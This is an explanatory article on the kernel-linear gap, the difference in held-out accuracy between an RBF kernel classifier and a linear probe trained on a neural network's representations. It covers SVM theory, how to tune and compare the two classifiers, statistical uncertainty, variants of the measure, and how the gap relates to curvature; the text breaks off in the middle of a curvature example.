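# Measuring nonlinearity in learned representations by comparing kernel and linear classifiers

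## The gap between a kernel classifier and a linear one

The kernel-linear gap measures how a neural network stores a property of its input. To compute it, researchers train two classifiers on the same internal features of the network. The linear classifier can separate the classes only with a flat boundary, while the kernel classifier can also use a curved one. The gap is the kernel classifier's accuracy on held-out examples minus the linear classifier's, and researchers often read it as the amount of nonlinearity, or curvature, in the features. The measure has no standard name. Papers call it an "SVM–LR gap", an "MLP–Linear gap" or a "linear separability gap", and some use a small neural network in place of the kernel classifier.

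### Representations and probes

A neural network processes its input in a sequence of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another. The list that a trained network computes at a given layer is that layer's *representation* of the input. The audio model CLAP, which Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) examined in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, produces 512 numbers for each sound clip, so each clip is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The axes of that space are unlabeled. If the network encodes differences in loudness, researchers have to find them in the arrangement of the points.

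The usual way to measure this is with a *probe*, a separate classifier trained on a frozen network's representations to predict a chosen property of the input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Their linear probe multiplies the features by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each class and converts the results into probabilities. Training it is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one.

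A probe's accuracy depends on both how much information a layer contains and how accessible that information is. A deeper layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it, because it is computed entirely from that layer. Yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes did better the deeper they placed them. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. They note that a photograph of a lion would warn a person in time, while a printout of raw bytes would not, even though the printout contains more information.

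A linear probe for a yes-or-no property uses a single direction in the representation space. Its score for a representation x is w·x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class. Only the component of x along w affects the score. Later layers of a network typically begin with weighted sums of this kind, which is why *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) treats linearly decodable information as easy, in principle, for downstream layers to decode.

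Many practical methods require a property to correspond to a direction in the representation. To monitor a language model for bias, one can compute a weighted sum for each input and raise a flag when it passes a threshold. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines the limits of this approach. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the representation while the network runs, to change what the network does next. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, takes directions from linear classifiers. Erasure subtracts the part of the representation that lies along the direction, so that the property should no longer be recoverable. When a flat subspace represents a concept, the ideal according to *MAxBench* (2026) is that everything needed to recognise the concept can be recovered from the subspace, and that the directions at right angles to it hold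 no further information about the concept.

Linear methods can fail unnoticed when a network stores a property nonlinearly. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from networks that model molecules and materials atom by atom. The experiment removed from the representations everything that a linear fit could attribute to chemical composition, then tested whether they could still be used to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear regression recovered nothing, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about −0.003, so a check with a linear probe alone would have indicated that the erasure was complete. Gradient-boosted trees, which are nonlinear, reached an R² between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same residual representations.

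*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tracked how language models represent the distribution they are about to predict from, and concluded that purely linear concept representations are often an inadequate abstraction. A feature such as the mean of that distribution could be decodable locally even though the representations as a whole curved. A measure of how far a given property's representation departs from linearity would therefore be useful, and the kernel-linear gap is a candidate that takes little compute to calculate.

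### The linear support vector machine

The linear classifier in these comparisons is often a support vector machine (SVM), in the form described in *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995). If a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, can separate two classes without error, usually many can. The SVM picks the one with the largest margin, meaning the widest empty band between the classes. Only the training points at the edge of that band, called support vectors, determine where the hyperplane goes.

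Real classes overlap, so the machine also has to tolerate mistakes. Code the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1, and give every training point i a slack ξᵢ, which is zero or positive. The linear SVM then solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every i.

Minimising the first term widens the margin, because the band has width 2/‖w‖. The second term penalises slack. A point on the correct side and outside the band has zero slack, a point on the correct side but inside the band has at most 1, and a misclassified point has more than 1. The penalty C sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, so a larger C favours classifying more training points correctly over keeping a wide margin. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) sets C to 10¹⁰, which penalises slack so heavily that the SVM effectively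 tests whether a hyperplane can separate two topics with no errors.

Logistic regression is the common alternative. It fits its weights by a different criterion, but its boundary is a hyperplane too.

### The kernel trick and the RBF kernel

A linear method can produce a curved boundary if we add all the squares and pairwise products of the original features as new features. A hyperplane in the enlarged space corresponds to a quadratic surface in the original one. But the number of features grows quickly. CLAP's 512 features become 131,840, and Cortes and Vapnik note that polynomials of degree four or five on 200 features may require a billion dimensions.

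The kernel trick, which they credit to Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), avoids building that space. Both the training of an SVM and its final decision use the data only through dot products between pairs of points. If some function k(x, z) of the original vectors equals the dot product of the enlarged ones, the machine can call on k and never write the enlarged vectors down. With a single feature x and the enlarged pair (x, x²), for instance, the dot product of two enlarged points is xz + x²z², which depends only on the product xz. The resulting *kernel classifier* scores a new point x by

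f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b,

where the sum runs over the support vectors and the αᵢ are positive weights that training determines. The function k, the *kernel*, acts as a measure of similarity. Each support vector votes for its own class, with more force the more similar it is to the new point.

Most studies of the gap use the radial basis function kernel, also known as the RBF or Gaussian kernel:

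k(x, z) = exp(−gamma · ‖x − z‖²).

The similarity is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. At gamma = 1, two points have a similarity of 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. The enlarged space behind this kernel has infinitely many dimensions, so the boundary can take very intricate shapes. *RBF SVM parameters*, a page in the documentation of the scikit-learn software library, describes gamma as the inverse of a support vector's radius of influence. A low gamma spreads that influence over a wide region and gives a smooth boundary, whereas a high gamma confines it to the immediate neighbourhood. The penalty C works as it does in the linear machine. Both settings affect the kernel classifier's accuracy, so the gap depends a good deal on how a researcher chooses them.

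### The definition, with an example by hand

Let A_linear be the accuracy of the linear classifier on held-out examples and A_kernel that of the kernel classifier, with the same features, labels and data split for both. The kernel-linear gap is

G = A_kernel − A_linear.

Accuracy is the usual score, but others can replace it, such as AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

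The gap can be positive, zero or negative. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, trained linear and RBF SVMs on 512-number representations of particle tracks from nuclear physics experiments. One of their networks had learned to distinguish events with up to two tracks from events with three or more. When they used its representations to sort events into three finer groups, the linear SVM got 70.1% right and the RBF SVM 78.2%, a gap of about 8 points. On another network's representations of three kinds of decay, both SVMs scored 99.99%, a gap of zero. When a network of the same design had random, untrained weights, the linear SVM scored 99.8% on these decays and the RBF SVM 99.3%, so the gap was slightly negative.

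A small artificial example shows how a positive gap can arise. Each input has a single feature x. Half of the inputs have x = 0 and belong to class 1. A quarter have x = −2 and a quarter have x = +2, and these belong to class 0.

On a line, a linear classifier is a threshold with one label on each side. A threshold at −1 that assigns everything above it to class 1 correctly classifies the points at 0 (50% of the data) and at −2 (25%), but misclassifies those at +2. By symmetry, a threshold at +1 with the labels reversed also gets 75%. A threshold beyond all the points gives them the same label and gets 50%. No threshold does better than 75%, because class 0 lies on both sides of class 1 and a single threshold can separate class 1 from the class 0 points on only one side.

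Adding the feature x² turns the three locations into the points (0, 0), (−2, 4) and (2, 4) in a plane, where the horizontal line x² = 2 separates the classes. On the original line, this boundary corresponds to two cuts, at about −1.41 and +1.41, with class 1 between them. The accuracy is 100%, so G = 100 − 75 = 25 points.

The RBF kernel also separates the classes, without anyone having to think of x². With gamma set to 0.25, the similarity is 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.02 at distance 4. We can score each point by its similarity to 0 minus its similarities to −2 and +2, and assign positive scores to class 1. (An SVM would choose its own weights, but equal ones are enough here.) The score is 1 − 0.37 − 0.37 = 0.26 at 0, and 0.37 − 0.02 − 1 = −0.65 at both −2 and +2. Every point is classified correctly, and the gap is again 25 points. The cuts fall at about ±0.82 instead of ±1.41, but this doesn't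 affect G because no data lie between the two pairs of cuts.

### Where the comparison came from

Cortes and Vapnik trace the choice between linear and nonlinear boundaries to R. A. Fisher, who showed in 1936 that the best boundary between two normally distributed classes is in general quadratic. It becomes linear when the classes have the same covariance, meaning that their spreads match in every direction. Fisher nonetheless recommended the linear boundary when data are scarce, because a quadratic one has too many parameters to estimate reliably. Cortes and Vapnik count data as scarce below roughly 10n² observations for n features, or about 2.6 million examples for a representation of 512 numbers.

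Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, used kernels to study a network's layers. For each layer, they used its features to compute the RBF similarity between every pair of 10,000 images. From these similarities they extracted the kernel principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in the kernel's enlarged space. They then fitted a linear model to only the first d components and recorded its error, e(d). If the error drops quickly as d grows, a few broad patterns of similarity are enough to solve the task, and in that sense the layer has made the task simple.

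In small networks trained on handwritten digits or greyscale photographs of objects, deeper layers reached lower errors with fewer components. The network's design affected how this improvement was spread across the layers. On the digits, a plain network began separating the classes in its first layers, while a convolutional network, whose connections suit it to images, did most of the separation in its last layers. *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (2013) later used the method to compare representations in brains and machines.

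Kernel analysis measured how many kernel components a layer needed, rather than subtracting a linear classifier's score from a kernel classifier's. Five years later, Alain and Bengio started from a similar question but dropped the kernel and fitted linear classifiers directly to the features. They noted that an RBF kernel with enough components can easily overfit the training set, so the number of components, d, has to stay small.

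In *Sparsity-Probe*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2021) made that remark an objection. They argued that linear separability in the projected space becomes trivial if d is large enough, and that there is no obvious way to choose a smaller value. It becomes trivial because an RBF kernel with all its components can separate any set of distinct training points, however they are labelled. They also criticized linear probes. Two classes are linearly separable only if their convex hulls, the smallest convex regions containing each class, do not meet. Classes shaped like interlocking spirals or concentric circles are therefore not linearly separable, even though a smooth curve separates them completely. The points on the line above are not linearly separable either, because the hull of class 0 runs from −2 to +2 and contains class 1. Ben-Shaul and Dekel's own tool measures how smoothly the labels vary across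 the feature space.

The kernel-linear gap is the difference between the scores of two older methods, a kernel classifier and a linear one. It doesn't require choosing d, because the kernel classifier uses the whole enlarged space. The penalty C and the held-out examples help prevent the trivial separation that Ben-Shaul and Dekel described. The penalty limits how closely the classifier fits the training data, and a boundary that merely winds between the training points scores badly on the held-out examples.

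### The intuitive case for the measure

Recent papers that use the comparison tend to explain it in a sentence or two. In *Data-driven characterisation of variable source light curves with multimodal representation learning*, Madarász, Marton and Audard (2026) trained a network without labels on the changing brightness of stars and other variable sources, then fitted a logistic regression and an RBF SVM to its 64-number representations. They treat the logistic regression as a direct test of linear separability and the SVM as also able to capture nonlinear structure. When the two score similarly, they write, "the representation has already done most of the organisational work". Wheeler and colleagues likewise treat the relative performance of their two SVMs as evidence of how a network arranges the classes, and attribute the larger gains from the RBF kernel to class structure that a linear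 boundary misses.

Martel and colleagues go furthest, stating that the gap between a small neural network and a linear probe "quantifies encoding non-linearity". They use an RBF kernel method as a second nonlinear reference. Their probes predict quantities instead of classes, so they report R² instead of accuracy. One of the quantities is the spectral centroid, the centre of mass of a sound's frequencies. On speech recordings, the linear probe's R² for it was below −1, far worse than always guessing the average, while the kernel probe reached 0.89. The pattern recurred with variations on their other data, and they infer from it that the spectral centroid generally "lies on a curved manifold that a single linear projection cannot recover". A manifold here is a smooth, possibly bent surface of low dimension near which the representations lie.

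Four premises lead from a difference in scores to the conclusion that G measures how curved the representation is.

1. Both classifiers train on the same features with the same labels, so the same information is available to both.
2. The linear classifier can use only flat boundaries, whereas the kernel classifier can use bent ones as well.
3. Any accuracy that the kernel classifier gains over the linear one must therefore come from bending the boundary, and the size of the gain measures the nonlinearity of the representation.
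4. Nonlinearity in a representation means curvature: the boundary has to bend because the surface on which the representations lie is bent.

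## How the gap is computed

The kernel classifier's gain in accuracy over the linear one can be attributed to its nonlinear decision boundary only if the two classifiers differ in no other way. If one classifier's hyperparameters are tuned more thoroughly, for example, the difference in accuracy partly reflects the tuning. The field has no agreed protocol for the comparison, but recent probing studies and older work on SVMs provide most of what such a protocol needs.

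### The procedure

1. Extract the features. Run every input through the frozen network and record the representation at the chosen layer. A language model produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers usually pool these into one vector per text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* averages over the tokens. Both classifiers then receive only the pooled vector, and G describes that vector.

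2. Split the examples into a training part and a test part, and keep related examples on the same side. An RBF classifier judges a new point by its similarity to training points, so a near-copy of a test example in the training part gives it an unearned advantage. Martel and colleagues split music by song, speech by speaker and single notes by instrument.

3. Fit any rescaling of the features on the training part, then apply it unchanged to the test part. Computing means and spreads from all the data leaks information about the test examples. The developers of scikit-learn do this in their own tutorial and call it "cheating a bit". Both classifiers should get the same rescaling.

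4. Choose the settings of each classifier by cross-validation inside the training part: hold out one fold of it at a time, train on the rest, and average the scores.

5. Retrain both classifiers on the whole training part with the chosen settings, and score them on the same test examples.

6. Subtract, and report the difference with an uncertainty that comes from comparing the two classifiers example by example.

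When data are scarce, researchers can repeat steps 3 to 5 five times, using a different fifth of the data as the test part each time. This is nested cross-validation, with an outer loop for scoring and an inner loop for tuning.

The effect of splitting related sentences across folds depends on the data. The bias-probe study used pairs of sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and kept all sentences with the same context in the same fold. When the researchers split at random instead, the linear probe's AUC rose by at most 0.011. But they had combined every demographic term with every context, so the context alone was a poor predictor of the label. In naturally occurring text, context may predict the label better, so random splitting could raise the AUC more.

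### Tuning with equal care

A linear SVM has one main setting to tune, the penalty C, while an SVM with an RBF kernel has two, C and gamma. The usual method is a grid search, which tries every combination of listed values and keeps the one with the best cross-validation score. The values are powers of 2 or 10, because multiplying a setting by a fixed factor matters more than adding a fixed amount to it. Huang and Lin, in *Linear and Kernel Classification*, searched 21 values of C, from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹⁵, and 19 values of gamma, from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2³, a total of 399 combinations. The scikit-learn developers suggest extending the grid whenever the best combination lies on its edge.

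Searching more settings for the kernel classifier than for the linear one biases the gap in the kernel's favour. Every validation score includes some luck, so the highest score in a search tends to overstate how good that setting is. Suppose all settings were equally good and their validation scores varied independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 21 linear settings would score about 1.9 points too high and the best of 399 kernel settings about 3.0, producing a gap of 1.1 points where none exists. On a real grid, neighbouring settings have similar scores, so the bias is smaller but still present.

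Huang and Lin avoid this by setting aside a quarter of the training data, which neither search uses, and comparing the classifiers on it. Nested cross-validation also avoids the problem and tests on every example once, but it takes a lot of computation. With five outer and five inner folds, tuning the linear classifier over 21 settings takes 525 fits, and tuning the kernel classifier over 399 settings takes 9,975.

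It is just as easy to tune the kernel too little. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) searched the same ten values of C, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁵, for a linear SVM and an RBF SVM, but left gamma at the software's default. Gamma is the setting that most directly controls how sharply the RBF SVM's boundary can bend.

### Gamma at its extremes

As gamma grows, the RBF similarity between any two distinct points falls to 0. *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel* (Keerthi and Lin, 2003) shows that, unless C is very small, the SVM then labels every training example correctly by drawing a tiny region around each example of the smaller class and assigning the rest of the space to the larger class. If 60% of the examples belong to the larger class, an SVM that has memorised the data in this way gets 100% on the training part and about 60% on new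 examples.

Milder versions of the problem appear well before the limit. *The role of feature space in atomistic learning* (Goscinski, Fraux and colleagues, 2020) used RBF features to reconstruct detailed descriptions of atomic arrangements from simpler ones. A high gamma made the reconstruction more accurate on the training structures but less accurate on new ones. Only low values of gamma reconstructed new structures more accurately than a linear method, and only slightly.

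At the other extreme, as gamma goes to 0, every similarity approaches 1. It might seem that the machine could then no longer tell any points apart. What happens in fact depends on C. When gamma is small, the kernel is approximately

k(x, z) ≈ 1 − gamma·‖x‖² − gamma·‖z‖² + 2·gamma·(x·z).

The classifier's score for a new point x is Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, and the training of an SVM forces Σ αᵢ yᵢ to equal zero. The parts of the kernel that are the same for every support vector, 1 and gamma·‖x‖², therefore cancel out of the sum. The part with ‖xᵢ‖² does not depend on x, so it only adds a constant. This leaves

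f(x) ≈ (2·gamma · Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ)·x + constant,

a weighted sum of the features, which is exactly the form of a linear classifier.

Training caps each αᵢ at C. If C stays fixed while gamma shrinks, the weights in the bracket shrink toward zero and the machine assigns every point to the larger class. To hold the weights steady, C has to grow in proportion to 1/gamma. Keerthi and Lin proved that if C = C̃/(2·gamma), the RBF machine converges to the linear SVM with penalty C̃ as gamma goes to 0. For instance, to match a linear SVM with a penalty of 1 at gamma = 0.0005, the RBF machine needs C = 1,000. This is why good settings tend to lie along a diagonal in a plot of accuracy against C and gamma on logarithmic axes, as scikit-learn's tutorial shows.

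The limit makes a shorter search possible. Keerthi and Lin first find the best penalty C̃ for the linear SVM, then try different values of gamma with C set to C̃/(2·gamma). On ten data sets, they compared this search, which tried 54 parameter settings, with a full grid of 441. The shorter search had the same test error on five data sets, a lower error on two and a higher error on three, and the difference was never more than about 1.1 points. The method suits the kernel-linear gap because it starts from the tuned linear classifier and adds nonlinearity step by step.

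Keerthi and Lin conclude that after a complete search over C and gamma there is no need to try a linear SVM, because the kernel search already includes it or a close approximation of it. A clearly negative gap therefore suggests a problem with the experiment, likely poor tuning or sampling noise. In practice, the kernel search may not match the linear classifier exactly. A real grid stops at some smallest gamma, and a lucky validation score can lead the search to pick a worse setting. The linear classifier may also be a logistic regression, which the RBF SVM approximates only roughly.

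The gap is sometimes negative in practice. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* compared an RBF SVM with a linear probe across 72 combinations of language model, type of bias and share of informative sentences, with 300 examples in each. The SVM scored a median of 0.068 AUC below the linear probe. The paper attributes this to variance, because with so few examples the SVM lost more by fitting noise than it gained by fitting structure. A search that reached the near-linear settings would have included a classifier about as good as the linear probe.

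### The default value of gamma and the median rule

Many studies skip the search over gamma and rely on a formula. The default in scikit-learn is

gamma = 1 / (d × variance),

where d is the number of features and the variance is taken over all the entries of the training matrix. Before version 0.22 the default was 1/d, so the same code can give different gaps under different versions of the library unless the features have a variance of 1.

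The default gamma puts ordinary distances between points in the range where the kernel can distinguish near from far. If each of d features has variance σ², two random points from the same distribution have an expected squared distance of 2σ²d. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) gives this calculation, with an extra term for points from distributions with different means. Multiplying the expected squared distance by the default gamma, 1/(σ²d), gives 2, so a typical pair of points has a similarity of about e⁻² = 0.14. For example, with 512 standardised features, gamma is 1/512, or about 0.002, and the typical squared distance is 1,024.

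The median rule does this directly by setting the kernel's width to match the median distance between all pairs of training points. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, note that the rule is very popular, that its origin is unclear and that little theory supports it. Its exact form varies. If H is the median squared distance, their definition gives gamma = 2/H for a kernel written as exp(−distance²/width²), while others use 1/H. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, sets the width in a slightly different kernel formula, which gives 1/(2H). The median heuristic can therefore give values of gamma that differ by a factor of four on the same data.

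The default and the first of these versions often agree. In the one-feature example with inputs at −2, 0 and +2, the variance is 2, so the default gamma is 0.5. The median squared distance is 4, so 2/H is also 0.5. At this value, the RBF kernel separates the classes without error.

Neither formula uses the labels, so the resulting gamma can be badly wrong for the task. Suppose the inputs lie at the whole numbers from 0 to 99 and the class alternates from each number to the next. The variance is about 833, so the default gamma is 0.0012, and neighbours with opposite labels have a similarity of 0.999. No practical value of C would let the RBF machine separate them. Both classifiers would score near chance and the gap would be about zero, even though the arrangement of the classes is highly nonlinear. With gamma = 5, the similarity of neighbours is 0.007, and an RBF machine trained on every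 position would classify new examples almost perfectly.

Both rules work better as the centre of a grid. Garreau and colleagues describe the common practice of trying the median value multiplied by powers of 2 in both directions. Alvarez proves that the RBF version of CKA, a score for how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, approaches the linear version as the kernel widens. The difference shrinks with the square of the ratio between the largest distance between points and the kernel's width. The SVM limit rests on the same approximation of the kernel, which suggests that the linear side of the grid should extend to widths several times the largest distance. At five times that distance, even the two most distant points have a similarity of 0.98.

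### The uncertainty of a gap

Suppose both classifiers label the same 1,000 test examples. Only the kernel classifier is right on 40 of them, and only the linear classifier is right on 25. They are both right or both wrong on the other 935, which contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. The gap is (40 − 25)/1,000, or 1.5 percentage points.

Write u for the first count, v for the second and n for the number of test examples. The standard error of the gap is

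√(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n = √(65 − 0.225) / 1,000 ≈ 0.8 points,

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points. The pairing helps a great deal. If both classifiers were right about 80% of the time and one treated their scores as coming from separate sets of 1,000 examples, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong outcomes, looks only at the disagreements. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each of the 65 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is

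(u − v)² / (u + v) = 225/65 = 3.46,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. Equally accurate classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. A gap of 1.5 points on 1,000 examples is thus suggestive at best. With 4,000 examples and the same proportions, the statistic would be 13.8 and the p-value about 0.0002.

The calculation assumes that the test examples are independent. If 1,000 audio clips come from 20 songs, there may be closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000. It is safer to resample whole songs at random, with replacement, and measure how much the gap varies. This kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, also gives an uncertainty for a gap in AUC, to which McNemar's test doesn't apply.

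Researchers often repeat an experiment with several random seeds and treat the runs as replications. When the seeds only re-split one sample, the runs share nearly all their data, and an unrepresentative sample affects every run. Averaging five independent results reduces the standard error to 45% of that of a single result, but only to 96% if the results have a pairwise correlation of 0.9.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* measured the effect of this mistake by running its whole procedure on pure noise, where a probe should beat chance significantly in only 5% of cases. Treating five seeds as five independent results produced false positives in 22% to 37% of cases. Using the standard error of a single run lowered the rate to between 7% and 11%. This was still too high because the classifiers for different folds share most of their training examples, which makes cross-validation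 scores vary more than the textbook formula allows. Widening the standard error by a factor of 1.4 brought the rate below 5%. These numbers are for one probe's AUC against chance, so a gap between two probes may need a different factor. Running the full pipeline on noise is a good way to find it.

Testing many layers or properties at once makes a false positive more likely. In the same noise experiments, a family of 24 tests without the widened standard error had between an 83% and 95% chance of at least one false positive. Anyone who computes G at every layer and reports the largest value needs to correct for the number of layers.

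The property is the unit of comparison when the question is whether kernels help across many properties. *SwordBench* compared linear classifiers on image representations with an RBF SVM and with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to classify tabular data. The nonlinear methods performed better slightly more often. But when results were paired by concept, their AUC did not differ significantly from that of either a linear SVM or logistic regression under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size.

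### Variants of the measure

Kernel ridge regression replaces the SVM when the property is a quantity, such as loudness. It minimises squared error, with a penalty λ on large weights, and finds the weights, one per training point, by solving a single system of equations, (K + λI)α = y, where K holds the similarities between all pairs of training points. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of training points, so Martel and colleagues capped the training set at 10,000 examples, and checked on their largest data set that 100,000 gave stable results. They rescaled each representation to length 1 and fixed gamma at 1 and λ at 0.001.

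R², the usual score for such predictions, has no lower limit, so the gap can be very large. For the spectral centroid of filtered white noise, the R² gap was more than 2. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.51 for the linear probe and 1.00 for the kernel, a gap of only 0.49. The linear probe had partly found the right direction but got the scale badly wrong, which greatly lowers R².

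A small neural network, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), is the most common substitute for the kernel classifier. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) studies whether language models represent the truth of medical answers linearly, and compares the AUC of a logistic probe with that of a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. To limit overfitting, the study uses a tenth of the training data to decide when to stop training early. It also includes a classifier simpler than the logistic probe, which has no fitted weights and uses the direction from the mean of one class to the mean of the other.

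With a network, the settings to choose are width and training time instead of gamma and C, and the result also depends on a random starting point. The two nonlinear methods can even give gaps of opposite sign. When Martel and colleagues predicted reverberation time in full music mixes, the linear probe had an R² of 0.77, the small network 0.79 and the kernel probe 0.75, so the gap was +0.02 with the network and −0.02 with the kernel, whose gamma was fixed. For the spectral centroid of the same mixes, the kernel probe did much better than the network, with an R² of 0.60 compared with 0.40.

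*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses a small network instead of a kernel classifier and compares selectivity instead of accuracy. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels, which subtracts what the probe can achieve by memorising. The paper's "linear separability gap" is the network's selectivity minus that of a linear probe. When the probes predicted the dictionary form of English words, the network was sometimes more accurate than the linear probe, but the gap was often negative.

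The gap can depend on which score is used. Accuracy depends on where the classifier puts its threshold, whereas AUC depends only on how it ranks the examples. Macro-F1 combines false positives and false negatives into a score for each class, then averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. *MedProb* (2026) trained logistic regression and a small network on the representations of models that answer questions about medical images. For the model Qwen3-VL-8B, the two classifiers had nearly equal accuracy (81.4% for logistic regression and 81.6% for the network), but the network's macro-F1 was 11 points lower (71.3% versus 82.3%).

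A polynomial kernel of degree 2 restricts the nonlinear classifier to quadratic boundaries. The classifier misses more complex arrangements, but a positive gap means something more specific, that products of pairs of features help predict the property. The kernel also has no width to tune, so it is useful as a quick check.

### A cheap test for whether a kernel will help

Huang and Lin used the degree-2 polynomial to predict whether an RBF classifier would beat a linear one without running the full kernel search. They reasoned that a quadratic classifier's accuracy usually falls between the two, so if it beats the linear classifier, the RBF classifier should too. They train a linear classifier on the degree-2 expansion of the features and recommend the RBF kernel if validation accuracy is at least 2 points higher than with the original features.

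The second method, MultiLinear, avoids the expansion by dividing the training points into clusters of nearby points and training a separate linear classifier in each. Together, the classifiers' flat boundaries approximate a curved one. The method uses about 5·ln(l) clusters for l training examples and applies the same 2-point rule.

The table gives validation accuracies, in per cent, for five of the 15 data sets on which Huang and Lin tried the methods.

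| Data set | Linear | Degree-2 | MultiLinear | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 75.7 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 96.1 |
| fourclass | 75.0 | 77.5 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| madelon | 58.6 | 56.6 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| a9a | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| german.numer | 77.2 | 75.9 | 68.5 | 77.3 |

MultiLinear gave the right answer on all 15 data sets, counting one borderline case. The degree-2 method was right on 10 of the 11 it could handle; the other four had too many features to expand. Its one error was on madelon, an artificial data set in which 96% of the features are useless, because the expansion added many more useless ones. After Huang and Lin removed the useless features, the degree-2 method gained 5.6 points over the linear classifier and gave the right answer.

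MultiLinear is also fast. On covtype, which has 581,012 examples, it took 51 seconds including the search for settings, compared with 616 seconds for the single linear classifier and 9,950 for the degree-2 method. But neither MultiLinear nor the degree-2 method estimates the size of the gap. On covtype, both gained about 5 points, while the RBF kernel gained 20.

Probing studies often have far fewer examples, which can make MultiLinear unreliable. With 1,000 examples, a quarter of them set aside, the formula gives 33 clusters of about 23 examples each, which is very few for fitting a classifier to 512 features. The german.numer data set has 1,000 examples and only 24 features, and MultiLinear still fell almost 9 points below the linear classifier. The RBF kernel didn't improve on the linear classifier either, so MultiLinear led to the correct conclusion, but a loss of that size could have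 hidden a real gain. Using fewer clusters would be sensible for small samples.

The same experiments include a negative gap too large to be test noise. On rcv1, a collection of news articles with 47,236 features, the linear classifier got 96.1% of the test examples right and the RBF classifier got 94.9%, even though the RBF search used the full grid of 399 parameter combinations. The test set has 677,399 examples, so the standard error of the difference is a few hundredths of a percentage point. An RBF classifier with nearly linear settings should have come close to 96.1%. Either the grid didn't include such settings, other settings scored higher in validation, or the difference comes from the two software packages, which penalise slack differently by default.

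## What the gap has to do with curvature

The last of the measure's four premises equates nonlinearity with a bend in the surface the representations lie on. But papers on probing use "curved" and "nonlinear" for at least three different properties, and only two of them can affect the gap.

### Three properties, often under one name

*Manifold curvature* is how much the surface of representations bends within the space around it. At any point, it can be measured by how quickly the surface curves away from its tangent plane, the flat plane that just touches it there. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r everywhere, and a straight line has none. Manifold curvature doesn't depend on labels, so a set of sound clips has the same curvature whether a researcher labels them by loudness or by instrument.

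*Boundary curvature* is the bending of the surface that best divides the classes. It depends on the labels as well as the positions of the points.

*Label nonlinearity* means that the property is not a weighted sum of the features. It differs from boundary curvature when the property is a quantity. Suppose a network stores the frequency of a tone along a straight line, at positions proportional to the logarithm of the frequency, and the tones are spread evenly along this line from 100 to 10,000 Hz. The best linear probe for predicting the frequency in hertz has an R² of only 0.76, because frequency grows exponentially along the line. A kernel probe can get close to 1, so the gap is about 0.24 even though the line is straight. If the probes instead classify whether a tone is above 1,000 Hz, a single cut at the midpoint separates the tones without error, and the gap in accuracy is zero.

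Martel and colleagues inferred from a gap in R² that the spectral centroid lies on a curved manifold. This inference requires ruling out that the network merely spaces the values unevenly along a straight line, which could also produce the gap.

For classification, we can write the gap out exactly. Let η(x) be the probability that a point at position x belongs to class 1. The best possible classifier predicts class 1 wherever η(x) is above one half. Suppose that unlimited data brought the kernel classifier to this rule and the linear classifier to the most accurate hyperplane. The gap would then be

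G = E[ |2η(x) − 1| · D(x) ],

where E is the average over the data, and D(x) is 1 where the hyperplane's prediction differs from the best one and 0 elsewhere. Where the label is certain, the first factor is 1 and a disagreement costs its full weight. Where the label is a coin toss, the factor is 0 and a disagreement costs nothing. In the three-point example, the best threshold disagrees with the correct labels at one location, which holds a quarter of the data, so this *ideal gap* is 25 points.

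No term in the formula measures the manifold's shape. Bending the manifold can change G only by moving the points so that a flat boundary fits their labels better or worse, and some bends leave the fit unchanged.

### One curve with different labels

A semicircle of radius 1 has a curvature of 1 everywhere. If points are spread evenly along it, with the left half in class A and the right half in class B, a vertical line separates the classes and the gap G is 0.

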